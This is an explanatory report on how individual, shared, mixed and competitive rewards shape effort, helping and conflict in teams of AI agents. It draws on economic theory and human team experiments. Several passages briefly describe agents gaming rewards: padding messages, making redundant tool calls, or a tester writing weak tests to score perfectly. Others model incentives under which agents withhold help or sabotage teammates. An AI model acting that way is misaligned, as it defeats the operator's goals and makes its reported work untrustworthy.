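# Shared, individual and competitive rewards in teams of different AI agents

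## Rewards, effort and conflict in a team of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that works toward a goal over many steps by opening files, running tools, writing text and responding to the results. A multi-agent team is several agents working on one task. Whoever sets up the team has to decide whether each agent's success depends on its own result, the team's result, or doing better than somebody else. Economists and psychologists have studied a similar choice in human teams for decades, but the research on teams of AI agents is recent, especially for teams that combine agents from different companies.

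Software development already has teams of this kind. GitHub's *Pick your agent* describes a service that lets customers run GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex in one code repository and assign several of them to the same task. Suppose an operator (the person or firm that runs the agents) uses all three to build a booking system. One agent writes the program, another writes tests for it, and the third reviews the code. The finished program passes 60% of the client's acceptance tests. On separate measures of their own work, the coder gets 0.9, the tester 0.5 and the reviewer 0.7. The operator has to decide what to score each agent on.

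### The reward structures

With these invented numbers, five scoring rules give quite different rewards:

| Structure | Rule | Coder | Tester | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | Own result only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Shared reward | Team's result, the same for all | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mixed reward | Half own result, half team's result | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Within-team competition | 1 for the best own result, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
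| Between-team competition | 1 for every member if the team beats a rival team that passed 55% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A prize for beating other teams is also a shared reward, since the members win or lose together. But if the winners then divide the prize by rank, teammates also compete with each other.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) uses a simple form of shared reward, training every agent on one collective result without estimating what each agent contributed. Shared reward creates the problems of free-riding (taking a share of the reward while doing less than one's part) and credit assignment (working out who contributed what).

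A mixed reward is a weighted sum of an agent's own result, *x*, and the team's result, *T*. The agent receives *wx* + (1 − *w*)*T*, where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The reward is individual when *w* = 1 and shared when *w* = 0. *COSAC* (2026) uses this formula for four language-model agents that answer science questions in turn, where *x* is the agent's own correctness and *T* is whether the team reaches a correct consensus.

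*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds the team and individual terms instead of averaging them. In its team of a coder and a tester, the team term is the share of trusted tests that the finished program passes. The coder's individual term is the pass rate of its code. The tester's is the pass rate of a known-correct program on the tester's tests, so a test that rejects correct code lowers the tester's score. The tester could presumably get a perfect individual score by writing tests so weak that any program passes them, which is one argument for keeping a team term in its reward.

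The technical literature divides rewards more finely than this. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) sorts them into eight families, including rewards for a particular role, for tool calls, and for deciding to start further agents. In this report, a role-specific reward counts as individual as long as it depends only on the agent's own work.

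### What "reward" means for an AI agent

The table does not define what an agent receives when its reward is 0.6. Writers on AI agents use "reward" to mean a training signal, a payoff stated in a prompt, or money, and a result about one of these may not apply to the others.

A training signal is a number that a training program uses to change a model's weights, the billions of numerical parameters that determine how the model turns input into output. Zhao and colleagues build on a common method called group relative policy optimisation. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a rule scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score, rescales the difference, and adjusts the weights so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average answers less likely. The scores are used only in this calculation, and the model doesn't receive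 them as a prize. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the two answers that scored 1 more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the agent's policy.

A payoff can also be part of a model's prompt. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called Escape Room, in which one agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever so that the other can go through a door and gain 10. The agents can bargain over a transfer of points, and a transfer of 5.5 would leave each with 4.5. These transfers don't change any model's weights. The points are text in the prompt, and they matter only to the extent that they change what the model writes next.

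A client may pay one operator for working software, or three operators for the work of their respective agents. Operators also have costs. GitHub (2026) charged customers one "premium request", a unit of their subscription allowance, for each coding-agent session during the public preview, whatever the result. None of this money reaches an agent, but it can lead the operator to make changes such as retraining a model, rewording its prompt or replacing it.

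Most commercial models are frozen while in use. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that training sets the weights, and that a user's prompt steers the answer to that one request without changing them. A payoff can therefore influence a frozen model only if the prompt states it. A payment or a score in the operator's spreadsheet has no effect on the model unless somebody tells the model about it. Earlier training signals still affect the model's behavior, so a model trained on team results may work with others differently from one trained alone.

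The operator of the booking system usually cannot retrain Copilot, Claude or Codex, so choosing a row of the table means deciding what to write in the three prompts and which agents to keep.

### Effort and how to measure it

Effort is the work an agent puts into a task. Much of it can be counted in tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), tool calls, files opened and tests run. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for developers who use Claude, describes a setting with up to five levels that affects every output token, including the visible text, the tool calls and the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The setting is a signal the model has learned to respond to, not a strict budget. According to Hallie, the only hard cap is a separate limit that cuts the output off midway.

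Hallie also gives a rule of thumb for telling a lack of effort from a lack of ability. If the agent skipped a file or never ran the tests, it put in too little effort. If it had all the relevant context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, the task probably needs a more capable model. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using only the team's final score, so to study effort they need the log of what each agent did.

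Token counts are also an imperfect measure of effort, especially across models. Models can split text with different vocabularies, so a thousand tokens from one developer's model may not be the same amount of text as a thousand from another's. A stronger model may also finish a hard task in fewer steps than a weaker one, so a low count doesn't always mean that an agent is slacking. Anthropic warns that the same effort level produces different amounts of thinking even in Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Comparing one model with itself under two rewards is therefore much safer than comparing two models. A high count can also come from padding. The survey of reward families lists inflated messages and redundant tool calls among the ways agents exploit rewards tied to the volume of messages or tool calls.

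Effort on behalf of teammates is harder to count. Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, imagine a software team of five language-model agents and list ways one of them could withhold effort. It could reason less, keep useful information to itself, approve code after a cursory look, pass work along, or leave out explanations that the others need. Some of these would lower that agent's token count, but the damage would appear in another agent's work.

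Yu and Pant treat the computing power that an agent uses as that agent's private cost, comparing it to a worker's time. But a programmer who stays late loses the evening, while the operator pays for a language model's tokens. Effort counts against the agent only if a designer builds a penalty for it into the agent's reward or states one in the prompt. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did the former for its model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where the team's reward includes a penalty for delay, according to *Avalon-M1*.

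### How agents can differ

Agents on a team can differ in developer, training history, ability, role and information, and two agents may differ in some of these but not others. *Dr. MAS* (2026) distinguishes agents that share one set of weights and differ only in their role prompts from agents that each have their own weights. In one version of the coder–tester team, Zhao and colleagues start both agents from the same base model and then update each separately, so the two share a developer but not a training history. Two Claude models of different sizes share a developer but differ in ability.

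Agents in almost any team have different information. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) treats this as a basic property of such teams, because each agent works from its own local context and does not automatically see the whole. In *COSAC*, all four agents start from the same small model, but the order of speaking is enough to give them different information, because later agents also see the reasoning and answers of earlier ones.

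A mixed team has agents that run on models from different developers or with different training histories, so one model playing three roles does not qualify. The booking team is mixed, but its members may differ in all five respects at once. If it does badly, the operator cannot tell whether the cause was the mixture of developers, a weak reviewer, or a tester that never saw the specification. Brand names are also an imperfect guide to how much the agents differ. In GitHub's announcement, Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI says that the first Codex model helped power Copilot, so two of the three agents have some shared history.

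### Conflict of interest, disagreement and felt conflict

Suppose the tester rejects the coder's program for the third time. Under within-team competition, the tester may gain from the rejection, because a lower result for the coder improves the tester's rank. This is a conflict of interest, since what raises one agent's reward lowers another's, and it can exist even when both agents agree completely about what the program should do. In research on human teams, *Competing Conversations* makes a related distinction between competition within a team, which is a rivalry of goals, and conflict, which is a clash of activities.

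A tester agent may think that the specification requires a cancellation button, while the coder agent thinks that it does not. They can disagree like this even under a fully shared reward, where neither gains from the other's failure. Organisational psychologists call a disagreement about the work task conflict. *Perceived Organizational Support and Workplace Conflict* defines it as differences in viewpoints, ideas and opinions about the work, and distinguishes it from relationship conflict, which involves tension, animosity and annoyance.

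If the coder and the tester were people, the third rejection might also make one of them angry. Felt conflict is this anger, distrust or rivalry, as distinct from its cause. The term comes from Pondy (1967), *Organizational Conflict*, which divides conflict into five stages: latent, perceived, felt, manifest and aftermath. According to a guide for managers from Concordia University, St. Paul, people can skip the felt stage and go straight from perceived to manifest conflict. Open conflict without feeling is therefore possible in this scheme, and a dispute between agents that feel nothing would be an example.

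Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether AI systems feel anything. A model writing "I am frustrated" does not settle the question, because models learn to write from human text, which includes expressions of frustration. From here on, we adopt the working assumption that AI agents do not feel conflict. They can still have conflicts of interest, which follow from the reward structure, and disagreements about the task, which can follow from differences in information or training.

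### Two games

Much of the research on cooperation uses two simple games in which individual and collective gain pull apart.

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among all members, regardless of who contributed. In an example from Yu and Pant with the same structure, a member of a six-person team can spend 5 extra hours on work that saves the team 12 hours in total. That member's share of the saving is only 2 hours, a net loss of 3. If all six do the extra work, each spends 5 hours and saves 12, a net gain of 7. A member who holds back while the other five do the extra work saves 10 hours and spends none.

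The multiplier here is 12/5, or 2.4, so each hour of work returns 2.4/6 = 0.4 hours to the member who did it. The tension exists only when the multiplier is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players. If the same 5 hours saved the team 36, the member's share would be 6 hours, more than the 5 it spent, and even a selfish member would do the work.

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Let two agents review each other's code, where cooperating means a careful review and defecting means a quick skim. The row agent's payoff comes first:

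| | Other reviews carefully | Other skims |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviews carefully** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Skims** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets a higher reward for skimming than for reviewing carefully, whatever the other agent does. Skimming gets it 5 instead of 3 if the other agent is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent skims. Yet if both skim, each gets 1, while both would have got 3 by reviewing carefully. A public goods game is also a prisoner's dilemma if it has two players, each contributes everything or nothing, and the multiplier is between 1 and 2.

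In the standard version of both games, the players choose at the same time and cannot make binding agreements. Experimenters often repeat the game over many rounds so that players can respond to what the others did. With AI agents, experimenters also have to choose whether to use the payoffs as training signals that change the model's weights or to describe them in the prompt of a frozen model.

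## What theory predicts about shared, individual and competitive rewards

In both games, each player gains by doing less than would be best for the group. Economists study the same problem in teams that divide what they produce. They call it moral hazard, the temptation to work less when nobody can see it and others bear part of the loss. The standard result comes from *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982).

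### Splitting one output

Suppose a team can measure its total output but not each member's contribution. Output is the sum of the members' efforts, and an effort of *e* reduces a member's payoff by *e*²/2. A member who keeps everything it adds gets a payoff of *e* − *e*²/2, which is largest at *e* = 1. If *n* members split the output equally, each keeps only 1/*n* of what it adds but still loses the full *e*²/2, so its best choice is *e* = 1/*n*.

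When four members each keep what they add, output is 4 and the total cost of effort is 2, leaving a surplus of 2. Under an equal split, each member chooses an effort of 0.25. Output drops to 1, the total cost to 0.125 and the surplus to 0.875. Every member is worse off than if all four had worked at full effort.

Yu and Pant summarise Holmstrom's result as "universal shirking". Everyone does work too little, but the members in this example still make a quarter of the efficient effort. In a public goods game, contributions instead fall to zero, because a member loses the same amount on every unit they contribute.

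Holmstrom's theorem shows that no formula solves this problem if it depends only on total output and always pays out exactly what the team produced. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills gaps in the original proof and explains the idea behind it. Suppose all four members are at full effort and one of them cuts back from 1 to 0.99. Output falls by 0.01, and the member saves about 0.01 in effort. To deter this, the formula has to cut that member's pay by at least that much. But nobody knows who cut back, so it has to cut everyone's pay by that amount, or about 0.04 in total. A formula that pays out exactly what the team produced can cut total pay by only 0.01, the amount by which output fell.

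Letting some of the output go to someone outside the team solves this problem. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. The bonus must exceed the cost of full effort, which is 0.5 here, and the four bonuses must total less than the output of 4. A bonus of 0.8 meets both conditions. If the other three members make full effort, the fourth gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by doing the same and at most 0 by doing less. Holmstrom concludes that this gives a team's owner a job the members cannot do themselves, which is to run a pay scheme that does not always hand out everything the team makes.

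This remedy is fragile, though. If three members do nothing, the fourth would need an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn a bonus of 0.8, so a team in which nobody works is also stable. The remedy also relies on everyone losing the whole bonus if anyone falls slightly short. If the measure of output is noisy, as with software tests that sometimes fail at random, a small shortfall only makes the bonus slightly less likely, and members can again be tempted to cut back. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that the remedy does not work in general for people who dislike risk. He finds that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low, can produce efficient effort from such people even though it pays out the whole output. Standard training methods aim to maximize average reward regardless of risk, so this exception probably matters more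 for people than for trained agents.

Holmstrom's argument concerns money, which a team has to divide, whereas a training program can give every agent the same score. If it rewards each of the four agents with the team's whole output, an agent gains 1 for each unit of effort and chooses *e* = 1. The rewards then add up to 16 for an output of 4. An employer who paid that much would go bankrupt, but a training program spends no money on rewards. The theorem therefore applies directly to three operators who split a client's fee, but much less directly to three agents in training.

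The argument also holds only if effort lowers the agent's reward, which in training depends on whether the designer has set a penalty for it. Without a penalty, an agent that receives a quarter of the output still gets the most reward by working as hard as it can. When there is a penalty, its effect depends on its size relative to the agent's share of the output. In group relative policy optimisation, which rescales the scores before each update, multiplying both output and penalty by four would leave the update unchanged.

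### How much weight the team's result needs

A mixed reward can make giving worthwhile in a public goods game if it puts enough weight on the team's result, and the weight needed can be calculated. In a game with *n* players and a multiplier of *m*, let α be the weight on the team's average payoff and 1 − α (the *w* of the mixed-reward formula) the weight on the agent's own payoff.

When an agent gives one unit, each player gets *m*/*n* back from the pot. The giver's own payoff changes by *m*/*n* − 1, which is negative. The team's total payoff rises by *m* − 1, so its average rises by (*m* − 1)/*n*. Giving increases the mixed reward if

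(1 − α)(*m*/*n* − 1) + α(*m* − 1)/*n* > 0.

Multiplying by *n* and collecting the terms in α gives

α > (*n* − *m*)/(*n* − 1).

For four players and a multiplier of 2, the threshold weight on the team's average payoff is 2/3. At that weight, each unit an agent gives loses it 0.5 × 1/3 through its own payoff and gains it 0.25 × 2/3 through the team's average, which cancel. If agents weighted their own payoff and the team's equally, every agent would be better off giving nothing.

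The threshold rises with team size if the multiplier stays the same. With a multiplier of 2, it is 8/9 for ten players and about 0.99 for a hundred. The threshold also depends on how the designer scales the team term. If α multiplies the team's total payoff instead of its average, the threshold for four players drops from 2/3 to 1/3, so readers can tell little about how cooperative a reward is from a weight reported without its scale. Yu and Pant build on an equivalent formula, in which an agent's utility is its own payoff plus a weighted sum of its teammates' payoffs. If every teammate has the same weight, that weight also has to exceed 1/3 in the four-player game.

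A mixed reward of this kind pays out exactly the team's total payoff. This is consistent with Holmstrom's result because the designer here can measure what each player gave. Each payoff is net of that amount, so averaging the payoffs also spreads the loss from giving over the whole team. Holmstrom's team cannot do this because it cannot see anyone's effort. An operator could do it with full logs of token use, but not with only the finished program.

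### What a prize for beating another team changes

A prize for the winning team can also make giving worthwhile for the individual player. In the same four-player game, a player who gives one unit loses 0.5 net. Suppose the team is competing against another team, and the extra unit raises its chance of winning by 0.1. If every member of the winning team gets a prize of *P*, giving adds 0.1*P* to the giver's expected reward. This is more than the 0.5 loss when *P* is above 5.

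The result depends heavily on the assumption that one more unit raises the chance of winning by 0.1. If the rival team is so far ahead that one more unit raises it by only 0.01, the prize has to exceed 50 per member. If the rival's members also give more in response to the prize, the extra giving may not make either team more likely to win. Both teams would still benefit from it, because each unit given produces two.

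A team prize leaves some free-riding in place, since a member who works for it bears the cost alone while all members share the better odds. Majerczyk, Sheremeta and Tian (2019), in *Adding Tournament to Tournament*, calculate the size of this effect in a contest between two teams of three. A team's chance of winning equals its share of the two teams' total effort. The winners receive two prizes of 180 points, and the organiser can divide one of them equally or award it within the team by a lottery that favors those who worked harder. The model predicts these efforts per member:

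| Incentives | Each member maximises its own payoff | Each team acts as one player |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Between teams only | 10 | 30 |
| Within teams only | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |

With between-team incentives alone, self-interested members exert a third as much effort as a united team would, because each receives a third of the prizes. Adding the lottery within the team raises effort to 30. But if teammates can agree to act as one, competition inside the team doesn't increase effort, since they can all reduce their effort together and still divide the same prize.

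These numbers make competition look better than it would often be in practice. In this model, effort affects only the chance of winning fixed prizes. If every member puts in an effort of 30, each team still wins half the time, so each member has spent 30 points for the same expected prize as at zero effort. Only someone who values the effort itself gains from it. The model also gives members no way to help or harm each other, and that is where a contest inside a team is most likely to cause trouble.

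### When a prize inside the team stops help

Suppose one agent can help another by explaining a confusing part of the code. The help adds 1 to the team's output, which four members share equally, so the helper gains 0.25. But the team's best member also gets a bonus of *B*, and helping a rival cuts the helper's chance of getting it by 0.05, a loss of 0.05*B* on average. If *B* is above 5, the agent does better by not helping, even though the team loses 1 unit of output.

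This assumes that helping takes no effort. If it takes effort worth 0.1 to the helper, the net gain is only 0.15, and a bonus above 3 is enough to stop the agent from helping. An agent that destroys one unit of a rival's output loses 0.25 through its share and gains 0.05*B* through better odds of winning the bonus. If sabotage takes no effort and carries no risk of punishment, it also becomes worthwhile at a bonus above 5. Any effort or risk raises that threshold.

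Early work on such prizes dealt with effort alone. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compared paying workers by rank with paying them for their own output. In their model, a worker's output depends on luck and on how much the worker chooses to invest in skill. The incentive to invest depends on the gap between the winner's and the loser's prize, multiplied by how much a little extra investment raises the chance of winning. By choosing the right gap, an employer can get risk-neutral workers to invest the same amount as they would under individual pay. Rank is also often easier to judge than output. For example, a reviewer who finds it hard to put a value on either of two programs may still be able to say which is better.

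Luck has to matter for competitive rewards to work, because if one contestant is almost certain to win, extra effort hardly changes anyone's odds. A team with one strong model and three weak ones could easily have this problem. Lazear and Rosen suggest handicaps when the employer knows the workers' abilities in advance.

In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) defined sabotage as any costly action by one worker that harms another's output. When pay depends on relative performance, a smaller gap between high and low pay reduces sabotage, which gives an employer a reason to pay workers more equally even if some are better than others. In their survey *Sabotage in Contests*, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) point out that the smaller gap also weakens the incentive to work.

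*Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives* (Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring, 2019) combines both effects in one model and tests it on students. Three agents each choose how much effort to put into their own work and how much to help their two teammates, with negative help counting as sabotage. All three receive a team bonus for each unit of the team's output, and the one with the highest individual output also gets an individual bonus. With a team bonus of 50 per unit, the model predicts the first two rows below. The third row follows from them, since each agent's output is its own effort plus the help it gets from its two teammates.

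| Individual bonus | 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help per agent | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Effort per agent | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Team output | 48 | 42 | 36 | 30 | 24 |

Effort rises fivefold across the table while the team's output falls by half. An operator who looked only at how hard each agent worked on its own task would think the bonus was a great success. Danilov and colleagues also calculate that three agents maximising their combined payoff would choose an effort of 12 each and help of 18. An individual bonus of 6,000 produces that effort but no help. Doubling the team bonus to 100 raises the individual bonus at which help turns into sabotage from 6,000 to 12,000. These numbers depend on the assumed costs of effort and help, but the direction of each effect does not.

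In a mixed team, the sabotage would also likely target the strongest model, which may be the one the operator most needs. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that if one contestant is likely to beat all the others, a rival who wants to win gains only by harming that one. Most of the theory in their survey supports this, although some of it predicts attacks on weak contestants instead.

Removing the bonus may not stop sabotage if agents expect the operator to change the rewards later. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* analyses team members who sabotage each other to push the owner toward a reward structure that suits them better. A commitment to pay everyone identically removes this motive, even when members differ in ability. Purely individual reward, with no ranking, gives agents no reason to sabotage or help each other, so they will not help if it takes any effort.

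### Working out who contributed what

Shared reward preserves agents' incentive to help each other, but it is a poor measure of each agent's own work. In a team of a hundred, most of the variation in the team's score comes from what the other ninety-nine did. An agent may do something useful while the score falls because of another agent's mistake. The difference reward and the Shapley value are two ways to calculate individual scores from a team result.

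Suppose the operator of the booking system could rerun the project with any subset of its three agents. The coder alone produces a program that passes 30% of the acceptance tests. With the tester it passes 48%, with the reviewer 42%, and with both 60%. Without the coder there is no program, so the score is 0.

An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result it would have had without that agent's action. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) traces the idea to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in 1999. In the booking team, the coder gets 60 − 0 = 60, the tester 60 − 42 = 18, and the reviewer 60 − 48 = 12.

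The subtracted number does not depend on the agent's own actions, so the agent cannot raise its own score without raising the team's. If the reviewer adds 6 points to the team's result, its difference reward also rises by 6. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from teammates. Wolpert and Tumer's *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* illustrates this with agents that each choose one night of the week to visit a bar. The comparison replaces one agent's choice with a fixed one, and the resulting signal degrades much less than the team's reward as the number of agents grows.

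The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, starts from the idea that agents join the team one at a time. Each is credited with what it adds on arrival, and its Shapley value is the average over every possible order. As Hua and colleagues write it, agent *i* receives

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*C*|! (*N* − |*C*| − 1)! / *N*! ] × [ *R*(*C* with *i*) − *R*(*C*) ],

where *N* is the number of agents, *R* is the result, and the sum runs over every group *C* that does not include *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *C* arrive before *i*. Three agents can arrive in six orders:

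| Order of arrival | Coder adds | Tester adds | Reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, tester, reviewer | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Coder, reviewer, tester | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Tester, coder, reviewer | 48 | 0 | 12 |
| Tester, reviewer, coder | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer, coder, tester | 42 | 18 | 0 |
| Reviewer, tester, coder | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **45** | **9** | **6** |

The Shapley values add up to 60, the team's actual result, whereas the difference rewards add up to 90. This makes the Shapley value suitable for dividing a fee, and Hua and colleagues have language-model agents estimate it when they bargain over points. But it is a weaker incentive than the difference reward. If the reviewer's extra 6 points appear whenever the coder is present, the reviewer's Shapley value rises by only 3, and the coder gets the other 3. The difference reward seems better as a training signal, which does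 not have to add up to any particular total.

The difference reward can undervalue agents that duplicate each other's work. Suppose the tester and the reviewer would each catch the same bugs, so that the program passes 48% with either or both of them. Removing only one doesn't change the score, so each gets a difference reward of 0, even though the score would fall to 30% if both stopped working. The Shapley value gives them 3 each.

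Someone also has to decide what it means for an agent not to act, because a missing reviewer, a careless one and an average one give different baselines. *COSAC* describes a version from Wolpert and Tumer that compares the team's result with the average result over the actions the agent might have taken. Suppose the reviewer reads carefully three times out of four, giving a team result of 60, and skims the rest of the time, giving 48. The average is 57, so a careful review scores +3 and a skim −9. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead draws the comparison action at random from the agent's past behavior.

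In a team that works in turns, holding everyone else's actions fixed can make little sense, because the tester would have written different tests if the coder had written a different program. *COSAC* therefore fixes only what happened before the agent's turn and averages over how later agents would respond.

The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. The difference reward needs one extra run for each agent, so three for the booking team. An exact Shapley value needs the result of every possible group: 7 for three agents, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes less computation but is less exact. Language-model agents also behave differently from run to run, so each result may need many repetitions. One substitute that needs less computation is a critic, a second model that learns to predict the team's result from the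 agents' actions. The wildfire paper describes COMA, a 2018 method in which the critic replaces the extra simulations. Value factorisation, another approach from game-playing research, learns to split the team's value into a part for each agent. With both approaches, the accuracy of the credit depends on how accurate the learned model is.

### What the predictions assume

These calculations all assume that an agent values its reward, foresees how its actions affect that reward, and responds when the reward changes. Economists make these assumptions about people as an approximation, and AI agents may fail to meet them in different ways.

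A trained policy may behave as if it valued the reward in situations like those it trained on, but it may not do so in new ones. A frozen model told "you will receive 5 points" may ignore the points and try to be helpful, or it may compete harder than the payoffs justify because the prompt resembles a contest.

A policy in training can learn by trial and error without foreseeing the consequences of its actions, but the trials have to include the relevant action. If an agent never helps a teammate during training, no update can make helping more likely. Small effects are also hard to learn. A statistician would want roughly 400 contests with the extra effort and 400 without it to reliably distinguish a 60% chance of winning from a 50% chance. The 0.05 change in the bonus example would take about four times as many. The teammates are learning too, so the best action may change before the agent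 finds it. A frozen model gets no such trials, so it has to work out the consequences from the prompt, including what its teammates will probably do.

A trained policy responds to a new reward only if training continues. An agent trained on team results and then placed in a contest with its teammates may keep helping them, at least until somebody retrains it or tells it about the contest. A frozen model may not respond to the payoffs in its prompt in the proportions that theory predicts. In the help example, an agent that followed the payoffs would help at a bonus of 4 and refuse at a bonus of 6. An experimenter can give a frozen model both prompts many times and count how often it helps in each case. If the counts match, the model is not acting on the payoffs near that threshold, whatever it writes about them.

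## Experiments and field studies with human teams

People do not follow payoffs exactly either. Dutcher, Oexl and colleagues (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams?*, summarise two common laboratory results, that people contribute more to public goods and work harder in contests than standard theory predicts. Some managers trust people to cooperate, while others expect competition to get more out of a team, perhaps even one whose members are at odds.

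The evidence on competition between teams is quite different from the evidence on competition within teams. Both kinds of competition also differ from ordinary team pay, in which members share a reward without competing against a rival.

### Rivalry between teams

In rope-pulling experiments published in 1913, Ringelmann found that groups of students pulled with less force than the sum of their individual pulls. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (1999), in an early version of *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, explain that groups may lose output because members free-ride, or because they all try hard but pull at slightly different moments or in different directions.

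Erev, Bornstein and Galili studied free-riding among orange pickers in 1993. According to *Team Incentives, Social Cohesion, and Performance* (Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues, 2020), the pickers free-rode substantially when team pay replaced individual pay. Teams picked more when they competed against each other in a contest than when their pay depended only on their own total. An orchard owner can count each picker's oranges, and so could use individual pay instead. A contest is more useful when only the team's total is visible.

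Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) compared several group incentive schemes in the laboratory, and contests between groups produced the highest output. *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* (Bornstein and Erev, 1994) reviews three experiments. In the first, identical players chose once whether to cooperate, and competition with another group made them more likely to do so. The same benefit appeared in the second, which took place in a real-life setting where people of different abilities chose how much to do over a longer period. The third tested whether the benefit came from payoffs or from motivation.

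A contest can use a variable payment between teams instead of a single prize. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* proposes that the team that contributes least pays the team that contributes most, in proportion to the gap between their contributions. In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a member loses 0.5 on each unit given. Suppose two such teams compete, the payment is *t* per unit of the gap, and members split it equally. Giving one more unit then moves the payment by *t* in the team's favor, and the giver's share of that is *t*/4, which exceeds the loss of 0.5 if *t* is above 2.

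This holds whether the team is ahead or behind, whereas a prize for winning has little effect on a team that is almost certain to lose. The scheme also needs no outside money, because one team pays what the other receives. In the laboratory, it raised contributions almost to the best possible level when experimenters chose suitable parameters.

### Coordination without free-riding

Competition can also help when nobody gains by doing less than their teammates. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002), in the published version of *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, had teams of seven students play a "minimal-effort" game. Each player chose a number *e* from 1 to 7, and the payoff depended on that number and on the lowest number *m* that anyone in the team chose. Their payoff table follows the formula

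60 + 20*m* − 10*e* pesetas.

If everyone chooses 7, each player gets 130. A player who drops to 6 gets only 120, so there is no reason to choose lower. But if one teammate chooses 1, a player who chose 7 gets 10, while choosing 1 guarantees 70. The players all want a high minimum, but each has to trust six others to choose high numbers.

In the contest, the team with the higher minimum received its ordinary payoffs and the losing team received nothing. If the teams tied, everyone got half their ordinary payoffs. In two control conditions, each team played for its own payoffs, and teams saw each other's minimum in only one of the two. Bornstein and colleagues later added a milder contest, in which everyone kept their ordinary payoffs and each member of the winning team got 100 pesetas extra. All versions lasted ten rounds.

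| Average number chosen | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, losers get nothing | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Contest for a bonus | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| No contest, other team's minimum shown | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| No contest, only own minimum shown | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

The students started at about the same level in every version. Effort stayed high in the harsher contest but fell by more than half without a contest, and seeing the other team's result did not prevent the drop. The average minimum, which determines how well a team does, rose from 3.2 to 4.1 in the harsher contest and fell to about 2.2 in both control conditions.

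Teams in the harsher contest raised their minimum after 51% of losses but only 23% of wins. Bornstein and colleagues suggest this is because a member of the losing team will get nothing anyway if the other players repeat their choices, and so loses nothing by trying a higher number.

In the harsher contest, a player who chose 1 was also no longer guaranteed 70 pesetas, because the team could at best tie, which paid 35. The researchers therefore added the bonus version, which kept that guarantee. Effort there was still higher than without a contest, but the evidence is weaker, with a one-tailed *p*-value of about 0.06. Some of the benefit of the harsher contest may therefore have come from removing the guarantee.

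The contest also lowered the players' earnings. Even if both teams chose 7 throughout, they would tie and each player would get 65, less than the 70 that any player could guarantee without a contest. If one team won with a minimum of 7, its members would get 130 and the losers nothing, which also averages 65. Higher effort in a contest therefore benefits whoever owns the output, but may leave the people making the effort worse off.

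### Payoffs and motivation

A rival team can increase members' effort by changing what they earn from it, which Bornstein and Erev call a structural effect. It can also have a motivational effect, making members want to win or feel loyal to their team even if their earnings from effort stay the same. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs to add a rival without changing what a player earns by cooperating.

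A game called the intergroup prisoner's dilemma makes this possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member of a three-person team has 5 points to keep or give. Giving them adds 3 points to every member of the giver's team, including the giver. In the version with a rival, it also takes 3 points from every member of the other team. Either way, the giver gives up 5 points and gets back 3, a loss of 2 regardless of what anyone else does. Players who care only about their own points would give nothing in both versions. If people give more when there is a rival, they must have a reason other than their own points.

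In 1994, Bornstein and Ben-Yossef compared such a game with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Participants were almost twice as willing to cooperate when there was a rival group, according to a University of Karlsruhe seminar presentation by Dengler and Mahl. They offer two explanations, that participants identified with their group and that they wanted to set themselves apart from the other one. Bornstein and Erev likewise conclude from their third experiment that motivation accounts for at least part of the extra cooperation.

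This kind of cooperation can be wasteful. In the invented example, a gift takes 5 points from the giver, adds 9 to one team and takes 9 from the other, so the six players together lose 5. An employer who owned both teams would prefer that nobody gave anything.

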